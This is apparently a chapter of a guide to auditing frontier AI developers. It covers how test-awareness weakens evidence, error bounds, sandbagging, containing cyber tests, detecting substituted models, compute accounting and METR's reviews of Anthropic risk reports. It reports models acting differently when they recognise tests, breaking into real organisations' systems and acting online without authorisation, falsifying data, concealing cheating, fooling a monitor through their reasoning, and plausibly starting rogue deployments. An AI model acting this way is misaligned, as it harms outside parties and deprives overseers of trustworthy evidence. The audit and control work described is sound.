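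A model may mention tests less often without being less aware of them. Opus 4.6 voiced awareness of testing less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic found that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so (quoted by Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). The trend also isn't steady, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models.

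Models may recognize a test without saying so, so Li and colleagues asked them directly. They showed 12 models a total of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

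Li and colleagues found two pitfalls for an auditor who repeats this. Questions chosen to work well on one model can work poorly on another, which makes the second look less aware than it is. The source of the real conversations also matters, because every model tended to rate text written by Claude models as more realistic. It is unclear how often a model that can sort records when asked would consider unprompted whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both the ability and the tendency, in simulations where the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company.

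Access to a model's internals offers a third way to measure its awareness of being tested. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to study a simulated conversation, set over months, in which Mythos 5.1 supported an emotionally dependent user and behaved well. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the translations described it as a scored exercise. Anthropic also found cases in which the model seemed to consider its setting fake and then broke the rules. Awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse in tests, and an auditor can't correct for it by always adjusting the results in the same direction.

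### What zero failures can prove

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. At any higher failure rate, the auditor would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound.

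Suppose the model recognises 80% of the runs as tests and behaves well in those, however it would behave otherwise. Only the other 600 could have revealed a problem, so the bound rises to 3/600, or 0.5%. The auditor can calculate this without knowing which 600 they were. For a model that handles a million such tasks a day, the upper bound rises from 1,000 failures a day to 5,000.

The same reasoning applies to imperfect grading. If u is the share of runs the model doesn't recognise and d is the share of failures the grader catches, the bound for n runs is roughly 3/(n × u × d). A grader that misses half of all failures would raise the bound in this example to 1%.

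The most important assumption is that the test runs resemble real use. Results from three thousand short chats in English don't bound how often an agent will fail when it works for ten hours. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 sessions, and the company listed very long runs, groups of agents, languages other than English and impossible tasks among the audit's possible blind spots.

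Test runs can also easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 runs are 100 repeats of 30 scenarios, and each scenario either always or never triggers the failure, the auditor has effectively run 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. The tests whose results Anthropic withheld for Haiku 4.5 consisted of variants of three scenarios. In the worst case, where all variants of a scenario give the same result, even a perfect score would have left an upper bound of 63%.

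The calculation also assumes that the model and its settings stayed the same, that the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance, and that the unrecognised runs were otherwise typical. The last assumption may be false, because the tests that a model fails to recognise could be the ones with the least incentive to misbehave. The auditor also cannot measure the recognition rate exactly, and should therefore report bounds for several possible rates. For 3,000 clean runs, recognition rates of 50%, 80% and 95% give bounds of 0.2%, 0.5% and 2%.

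When a model fails in some runs, similar arithmetic shows how much its awareness of being tested could have lowered the failure rate. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. If Astra had recognised 80% of its runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the rest would be 0.85%, still far below Sol's. Awareness could explain the whole gap only if Astra had recognised more than 99% of the runs. That is conceivable, because they all came from one artificial scenario, but the improvement is probably at least partly real.

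In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A developer could fairly object that no result would then count in its favour. An auditor can make a clean record more informative by testing the monitors separately, for example by instructing a model to misbehave and counting how often they catch it.

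### When a low score means inability

Tests of ability are easier to interpret when the model succeeds. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it fails, the test shows only that it didn't succeed with the tools, instructions and time it was given. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound.

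Developers still have to argue that some abilities are absent. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of the design skills someone would need to create a new kind of biological threat. Astra did not pass the Critical threshold in any of them, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards in that area. The scores alone don't establish this conclusion, though it may well be right.

Before concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an auditor would want the tests repeated on a version without refusals, with the best available tools and some fine-tuning on similar tasks. The scores should level off well below the threshold as testers put in more effort. The case is much stronger if the model also fails at easier steps that the dangerous task requires, because several independent signs of weakness would all have to be misleading for the conclusion to be wrong. The auditor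 would also need a reason to think that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which is now the hardest part to establish. Even then, the auditor should conclude only that the model is unlikely to have the ability at present, since outside researchers may soon find a better method of eliciting it.

### Keeping the tests contained

Strong elicitation makes tests more dangerous because the auditor gives the model its best tools and often turns off its safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. An assessment Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access,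 but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Before every run, an auditor should therefore try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment, using the same connections the model will have. The auditor should also tell the model which systems are in bounds, since none of the four sets of instructions did. The UK institute's results for Astra suggest that this helps a great deal, but 2 violations in 500 runs is far too many for instructions to be the only barrier. The model also needs a way to stop. In one incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

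Live monitors should halt a run as soon as the model probes the boundary or reaches the internet. They need to judge actions separately from the model's explanations. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the worst incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it classed everything as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The auditor should also keep complete logs and search them after each run. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of runs with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident only while gathering transcripts for METR.

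Some tests need a real internet connection. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic reports that the model took unauthorised actions online. In such tests, the auditor should allow access to only a short list of destinations and have someone watching who can cut the connection. The contract should also settle who warns the owner of an affected system and who pays for any damage. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and auditors should expect similar terms.

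Containment makes it harder to learn how a model behaves outside a test. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its earlier audits, so it re-created the worst incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic can't tell how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulation. An auditor can make a test more realistic by filling a sealed environment with real tasks and realistic files, but shouldn't do so by connecting the model to systems whose owners haven't agreed to take part.

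## Detecting false records and substituted models

An auditor learns little from rerunning tests if the developer supplied the wrong model or kept false records. Either can happen through carelessness or on purpose, and a check that catches careless mistakes may be useless against someone who expects the check.

### Error, selective disclosure and fraud

An *honest error* is a false record or wrong configuration that nobody intended. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. An auditor who tested an unaffected copy would have described a better model than some customers were using.

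In *selective disclosure*, every record is true, but the developer chooses which ones to show. For example, a developer might train 50 versions of a model and submit the only one that passes a fairness test. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that an auditor could retrain the submitted version from the same code and data and find nothing wrong, because nobody tampered with it. The auditor would need to know about the other 49 versions, which may show up in records of the computing power used. Hand-edited weights are easier to catch because the edit appears in the code.

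*Fraud* is deliberate falsification, and it can involve the product as well as the paperwork. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The cars would have passed again if the official test had been repeated more carefully. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and published their findings in 2014.

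Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. A developer could also rig tests on purpose without altering the model, for example by sending requests from the auditor's account to a better-behaved version. To check for this, the auditor can open ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to the auditor, and compare the answers from both kinds of account.

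| | Checks that often catch it | Checks that often miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Rerunning tests; comparing the tested settings with the live ones; matching log entries to raw data | Reading the developer's summary |
| Selective disclosure | Matching the list of training and test runs to compute records; samples that the auditor draws | Rerunning the tests the developer chose to show |
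| Fraud | Ordinary accounts; records held by other companies; tamper-evident logs; reports from employees | Any test the developer can recognise; any record it can rewrite |

### Comparing the audited model with the deployed one

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two identical models can give different answers to the same question. The auditor therefore needs to collect many answers from each model and use a *two-sample test*, which estimates how often a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance if the models were the same.

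Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheap test of this kind. They gave each model 25 prompts, collected about ten answers to each, and compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair, they counted the positions at which both answers had the same token, meaning the same word or piece of a word. The distance between models A and B is then

D = (average matches within A) + (average matches within B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B).

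For example, suppose two answers from A match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from B, but an answer from A and one from B match at only 9. D is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas it would be close to zero for identical models. To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

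In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compressing a model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published, and some differed by as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The test doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch, which may be that a company compressed the weights to save money or made a mistake in its settings.

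Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later tried to fool the test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* by simulating a provider that sends only some requests to a compressed copy of the model. When the copy handled 20% of requests, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, it usually missed the substitution even when the copy handled every request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods, and none reliably detected the less heavily compressed of two copies of Google's Gemma or of a Mistral model. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because the provider can instruct it to give a false name.

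A complete swap is easier to spot. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three resellers with a *fingerprint*, a set of questions whose answers help identify a model. In 11 cases the fingerprint pointed to a different model from the one advertised. For example, two resellers' "GPT-5" looked more like a small Chinese model.

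Zhang and colleagues also checked their methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew the right answers. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. The test from Gao and colleagues missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest services 4.67% of the time. These are good results, but a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

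A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the service is the same, either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the model's fingerprint, yet they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The cause is unknown. An auditor who confirmed only the model's identity would have missed this difference.

Resellers can also try to evade fingerprinting. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that someone can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A reseller can instead spot odd-looking test questions and send them to the genuine model. *KBF* (2026) therefore uses ordinary-looking questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which the reseller had substituted another model for 15% of requests.

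Most of this work concerns resellers and hosting companies, so it shows how well the methods perform but gives little evidence of how often frontier developers substitute models. An auditor inside a frontier developer has better options than a customer. It can compare the weights file on the machines serving the public with the file it tested, and ask for token probabilities from the live service. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities are the strongest evidence available without special hardware, though they vary slightly between machines. The auditor should still run a two-sample test through ordinary accounts, because the developer chooses which machines the auditor sees.

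### Watching for later changes

After confirming that the two models match, the auditor needs to know if the deployed one changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked for changes by sending the single letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities of the first token in the reply. In a laboratory test, this method could detect as little as one step of extra training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for running Gao and colleagues' test hourly. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. When they asked four of the companies to confirm some of these, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

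Researchers found that only 23% of the services they checked return token probabilities, so they later developed a method that needs only ordinary text. It looks for short prompts on which the model's two most likely next words are almost tied. At the setting where a model normally always gives its most likely word, a tie makes the output vary between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and then the same word comes up every time. In 23 days of monitoring, this method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. One of these changes matched a public notice that the host had switched to a different model.

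Both methods can flag a harmless software update, so they are most useful for deciding when to examine the system again. A developer that recognised the auditor's prompts could also keep the model's answers to them constant while changing everything else, so the auditor should vary the prompts and accounts it uses.

### When the developer knows the questions

Meta's Ad Library lets outsiders search the advertisements on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators would have seen fewer scams even if other users were seeing as many as before.

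Researchers call it *fairwashing* when a company makes an unfair system look fair. Most of the theory concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Suppose a regulator sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and will fail the lender if the approval rates differ by more than 5 percentage points. If the true gap is 6 points, the lender needs to change only two answers to pass, because each one moves a group's approval rate by half a point.

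The regulator could include applications whose true outcome it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If it knows the outcomes of 20 of the 400, it has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the two false answers. Godinot and colleagues propose making the lender decide on a much larger set of applications. The regulator then uses a cryptographic technique to read the answers it wants without revealing which ones. The lender has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which gives the regulator more chances to catch it.

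In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied how an auditor's knowledge of the task can help in an audit. They assumed that the company receives all the questions at once, knows they come from the auditor, and can change its answers without changing its service to customers. They also assumed that the auditor's expectations are accurate enough that it always finds an honest company's answers plausible, and that it finds at least one fair set of answers plausible too.

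A company that knows what the auditor expects can always pass by giving answers that are both fair and plausible, so an auditor that relies on a public dataset is easy to fool. If the auditor has instead collected its own examples with known correct answers and kept them private, the company has to guess which false answers will look plausible. Each answer it changes may be wrong, and if too many are wrong, the auditor will detect the manipulation.

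The researchers tested this on celebrity photos and US census data. Depending on the task, the company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to detect smiling, using more examples eventually left almost no room to hide a gap. In harder tasks, the company could still hide part of the gap even with 5,000 examples, because unmanipulated models also make more mistakes on those tasks and the false answers don't stand out.

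Private examples help less in an audit of refusals. A developer that wanted to look safe would refuse every dangerous request from the auditor. Refusing is also the correct answer, so the auditor wouldn't see any suspicious mistakes. The theory includes a similar result, that an auditor's examples can't expose a company that is faking fairness if the examples are perfectly fair. Comparing results from the auditor's account with those from ordinary accounts works better for refusals.

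A developer can also make false answers look natural. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) simulates a developer that secretly runs the model on a different question from the one the auditor sent, so every reply is a genuine output of the model.

### Sampling the records

A log may contain millions of entries, so the auditor has to check a sample. If 1% of the entries are false and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to about 26%, and the auditor would need to check roughly 3,000 entries to reach 95%.

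If the auditor recognises only half of the false entries it sees, the 95% falls to 78%. The auditor should therefore compare entries with something the log's author didn't write, such as network traffic or a supplier's bill. It should also check every record on which a major decision depends, since one false entry about a release threshold could matter more than a thousand false entries elsewhere.

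Auditors have to draw the sample themselves. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company choosing the sample can make it look representative and fair even when the full data is unfair. Larger samples make this manipulation harder.

Even a perfect sample of the log can't include a record nobody kept. To find missing records, the auditor has to start from something that happened and look for the record of it. METR did this when it traced messages from the Hugging Face attack back to transcripts. But an auditor can't start from a message or a transcript if the developer has hidden an entire training run.

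### Accounting for the chips

*Compute accounting* compares the available chip-hours with the work the developer has declared. It can expose a hidden training run because even a run that may have left no paperwork must have used chips. The auditor shouldn't take either figure from the developer's own totals. It can count the chips using purchase records, rental contracts and visits to data centres, and check a sample of the declared work against electricity use and the machines' own records.

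Even a small share of unexplained chip time can be enough for a secret training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year. If the auditor can account for 99% of them, the remaining 8.8 million could run 10,000 chips for five weeks. The auditor could rule out a secret run as large as the one that produced a flagship model, but not a short run that removed the safeguards from an existing model.

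A developer could also rent chips under another company's name, or record a training run as customer use. The auditor can ask cloud providers to confirm what they rented out, and ask the developer to reproduce a random sample of its declared work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compute accounting is technically hard, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to accept many claims about computing power without verification.

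### Cryptographic and hardware proofs

Several techniques could reduce how much the auditor has to take on trust, but most are still far from working at the scale of a frontier model.

The simplest method is a *hash commitment*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Each evening, the developer hashes the day's log together with the previous day's hash and sends the result to the auditor, who learns nothing about the log's contents. Months later, the auditor asks for the logs and recalculates the hashes. If anyone has changed or deleted an old entry, the hashes for that day and every later day won't match. This would help against the kind of destruction that occurred at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi in 2015,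 when employees deleted thousands of documents shortly before the emissions scandal became public. It doesn't help if an entry was false when it was written.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, applies this to audits:

1. The developer publishes hash-like commitments to its training data and weights.
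2. It publishes a proof that training on that data produced those weights.
3. The auditor asks a question in the form of a program, such as one that checks whether a certain copyrighted image is in the data.
4. The developer runs the program privately and returns the answer with a second proof.
5. The auditor checks both proofs against the commitments.

The developer keeps its data and weights secret but has to reveal the model's architecture. The main obstacle is the time each proof takes. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A busy service couldn't prove every answer at that speed, but it could commit to all its answers and then prove a few that the auditor picks at random.

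An *attestable audit* uses a secure enclave (a sealed part of a computer) to prove which test ran on which weights. The chip calculates hashes of the agreed test program, the weights and the questions, and runs the test. It then signs a statement containing the hashes and the result, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature and confirms that the hash of the weights matches that of the deployed model.

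Running a model in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates the computation and signs a record of what ran, is much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof. Cai and colleagues tested this protection on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, running on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at once, it reduced throughput by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the first word by 16%. The chip is the weak point because the developer usually has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. Someone with such a key could sign a false result.

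*Proof of training data* checks how the developer made the model. In the version that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, the developer commits to its data, its code, the random numbers it will use and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then repeats randomly chosen stretches of training between checkpoints. The weights at the end of each stretch should match the developer's, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. The auditor also checks whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it has supposedly just seen, because models briefly remember recent examples better than older ones.

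If a run has 1,000 stretches, repeating ten of them takes about 1% of the original computing power. But if the developer falsified 5% of the stretches, those ten would have only a 40% chance of including a falsified one. The memory check is useful because it takes so little computing power that auditors can apply it to many more stretches.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Cost | Largest known run |
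|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A file hasn't changed since a given date | Whether the file was true or complete | Almost nothing | Works for a model of any size |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave an answer, or came from the committed data | Whether the developer has other models or data | Minutes per answer for a large language model; much more for training | 13 billion parameters for answers; image classifiers and simple recommender systems for training |
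| Attestable audit | An agreed test gave this result on these weights | Whether the test is good; whether customers get the same weights; whether someone has broken into the chip | About 3% of output on a busy server, plus the work of setting it up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in AVERI's pilot; Google hasn't published its size |
| Proof of training data | The recorded data and steps produced these weights, in the parts the auditor repeated | Small additions to the data; parts the auditor didn't repeat; other training runs | The share of training that the auditor repeats, plus storage for the checkpoints | About 1 billion parameters |

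Developers could start using hash commitments now, and auditors should ask for them at the start of every contract. For now, the other methods suit only a few narrow claims. Brundage and colleagues expect cryptographic and hardware checks to be needed mainly for assurance level 4. None of the methods can reveal a machine that the developer never connected to the system.

### Evidence from employees

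An employee may know about that machine. In August 2015, after regulators had spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain the road tests, an employee disobeyed superiors and told California officials about the software.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and rewards for people who report theft or unaccounted-for computing power. Rewards could attract false reports, so it would make sense to pay only after the auditor confirms the information.

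An auditor can use an employee's report to decide where to look but shouldn't rely on it alone, since the employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. If an engineer reports that colleagues ran a safety test 12 times and kept the best score, the auditor can ask for the records of every test that month. A broad request also makes it harder for managers to work out who reported the problem.

The more people who know about a fraud, the harder it is to keep secret. If 50 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the same threat of dismissal or a lawsuit can silence everyone at once. The number of people who know may also shrink as companies hand more of their work to AI agents.

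Legal protection for staff who speak to auditors is incomplete. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't list private auditors among the recipients. The audit contract should therefore free staff from their confidentiality agreements when they speak to the auditor and forbid the company from punishing them for it. Staff also need a way to contact the auditor from their own phones, because the company can monitor its own devices.

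## Reporting the findings

Most people who rely on an audit see only the report. A statement such as "we found no problems" could come from an auditor who searched for a year or from one who had almost no access to the system. The report therefore has to give readers enough information to judge how much to trust its conclusion.

### What a report must contain

An audit report should open with the claim, the criterion, the *scope* (the models, settings and dates the auditor examined) and any exclusions, with a reason for each. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. The review put this exclusion in a footnote, but one that large should be in the first paragraph.

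The audit report then gives the assurance level and the evidence: what the auditor saw, what the developer refused to show, and what the auditor took on trust. Auditors can easily leave out what they took on trust. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR wrote out the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts, since such penalties could have taught it to hide them. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. METR published the assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, and it had interviewed only one employee to check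 them.

Auditors should report their *conclusion* on each claim separately from their *reservations*, which are the doubts that remain when the work is finished, including any disagreement within the audit team. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that "most" of the METR staff on one assessment shared its central judgement, so readers can infer that the judgement was not unanimous.

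The report should also disclose any redactions and *conflicts of interest*, such as fees, shares or family ties. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, both of which are worth money. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove.

### A conclusion worded badly and well

Suppose an auditor has checked the filters on Heron, the imaginary model whose first year served as an example earlier. It might write:

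> After an extensive independent audit, we found no evidence of significant weaknesses. Heron's safeguards are robust and reflect industry best practice.

Or it might write:

> We examined whether Heron's filters against cyber misuse ran on every route to the model throughout July. They ran on eight of the nine routes, and the developer refused us access to the ninth, its contractors' platform. The filters stopped 1,164 of 1,200 attacks that the developer had not seen (97%), above the 95% pass mark we had set before testing. We did not test attackers who work on a single attempt for more than two days. This is a level 2 audit, which means we looked for mistakes and would probably have missed a sophisticated fraud. We accepted the developer's list of staff exemptions without checking it. The developer removed two passages about how the filters work, and neither affects our conclusion. The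 developer paid us a fixed fee of $1 million. Our conclusion no longer applies if the weights, filters or tools change.

Everything in the first version could be true. An auditor who barely looked can truthfully report "no evidence", and "robust" has no defined threshold. But the first version omits the refused route, which is what a buyer would most want to know about.

A developer will probably quote only one sentence of the conclusion in its press release. The auditor should therefore put the biggest exception in the same sentence as the result, as the second version does with the ninth route. The contract can also forbid the developer from quoting the result without the exception.

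### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first two reviews in the table cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later disaster. The third covers the risk that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research.

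| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Rigorous enough in total, with 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Evidence mostly clear, but several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments |
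| May 2026 | Risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is very low | Agreed | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |

Anthropic's risk reports look less dependable in the last column than in the third, because METR was relying more on evidence from elsewhere. The table doesn't prove that Anthropic's arguments were getting worse, since the May review covered a different kind of risk.

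In October 2025, METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything a monitor could catch. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited. By March 2026, METR was worried that Opus 4.6 had recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and METR's confidence depended partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

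Anthropic was fairly open about the first review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released METR's review together with one by Anthropic's own staff in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, so readers could compare the two.

### The missing answer in the May 2026 review

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk from automated research was very low. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because the model had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests.

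The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. Even if everyone had chosen "Unlikely", their answers would not have shown that the risk was very low.

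Five of the 16 people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary: one participant did not directly answer, and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

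One exception among the 16 answers would hardly have changed the overall picture, but it would have made "none" false. The follow-up could also have made the answers more reassuring, because people may be less willing to report a high risk in a conversation with a colleague than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

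METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Even if the model could not *fully* automate research, the risk might not be low, because progress might still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and humans chose only the direction of the research. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but marked the inference from the first claim to the second as "uncertain".

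METR graded each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with the conclusion mainly because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

The two verdicts are useful for different decisions. A customer deciding whether to keep using Opus 4.6 needs to know whether the risk is low. Someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next risk report needs to know whether the company's method works, because a new model won't have months of public use to make up for a weak survey. A single grade would have misled one of them, since "agree" would have implied that METR endorsed the survey and "inadequate" would have suggested that the model was dangerous.

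### Correcting facts without steering the verdict

A developer should see the draft of an audit report, because auditors can misread a log or print a secret without realising it. But it should be able to change the verdict only by providing evidence. Before sending the draft, the auditor can give a dated copy of its verdict to someone outside both organisations. The developer then gets a fixed period, perhaps a week, to identify each sentence it thinks is wrong and explain why. The auditor decides what to change and publishes a list of the changes that affected a finding. If the developer still disagrees, it can publish a reply alongside the report.

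Auditors face a harder decision when the developer responds to the draft by correcting its own documents. The corrections are welcome, but they can remove the evidence of the original problems. An earlier draft of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed many of the issues that were dropped, and METR recorded the earlier figures in a footnote.

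METR handled this better in March and May 2026, when it published two versions of each review. One assessed Anthropic's report as METR had received it, and the other allowed for the corrections METR expected. In the original May review, METR treats the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue with Anthropic's presentation of the evidence. The updated review rates the presentation as sufficient and mentions the missing answer only in a footnote and an appendix. METR recommends that readers use the original.

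Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review and to redact sensitive information from it, but did neither. METR could say publicly at any time that the review was under way. This was a useful protection because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

The arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 was weaker. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its pre-release evaluation, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version for Anthropic's system card. METR's approval means it accepted every sentence, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic wrote any of them or removed others. An auditor should take comments from the developer and make all the edits itself.

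### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), METR did its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. The assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the models were improving.

METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. According to METR's *Progress Report*, the tests of ability included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It organized the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

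The main conclusion was that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust.

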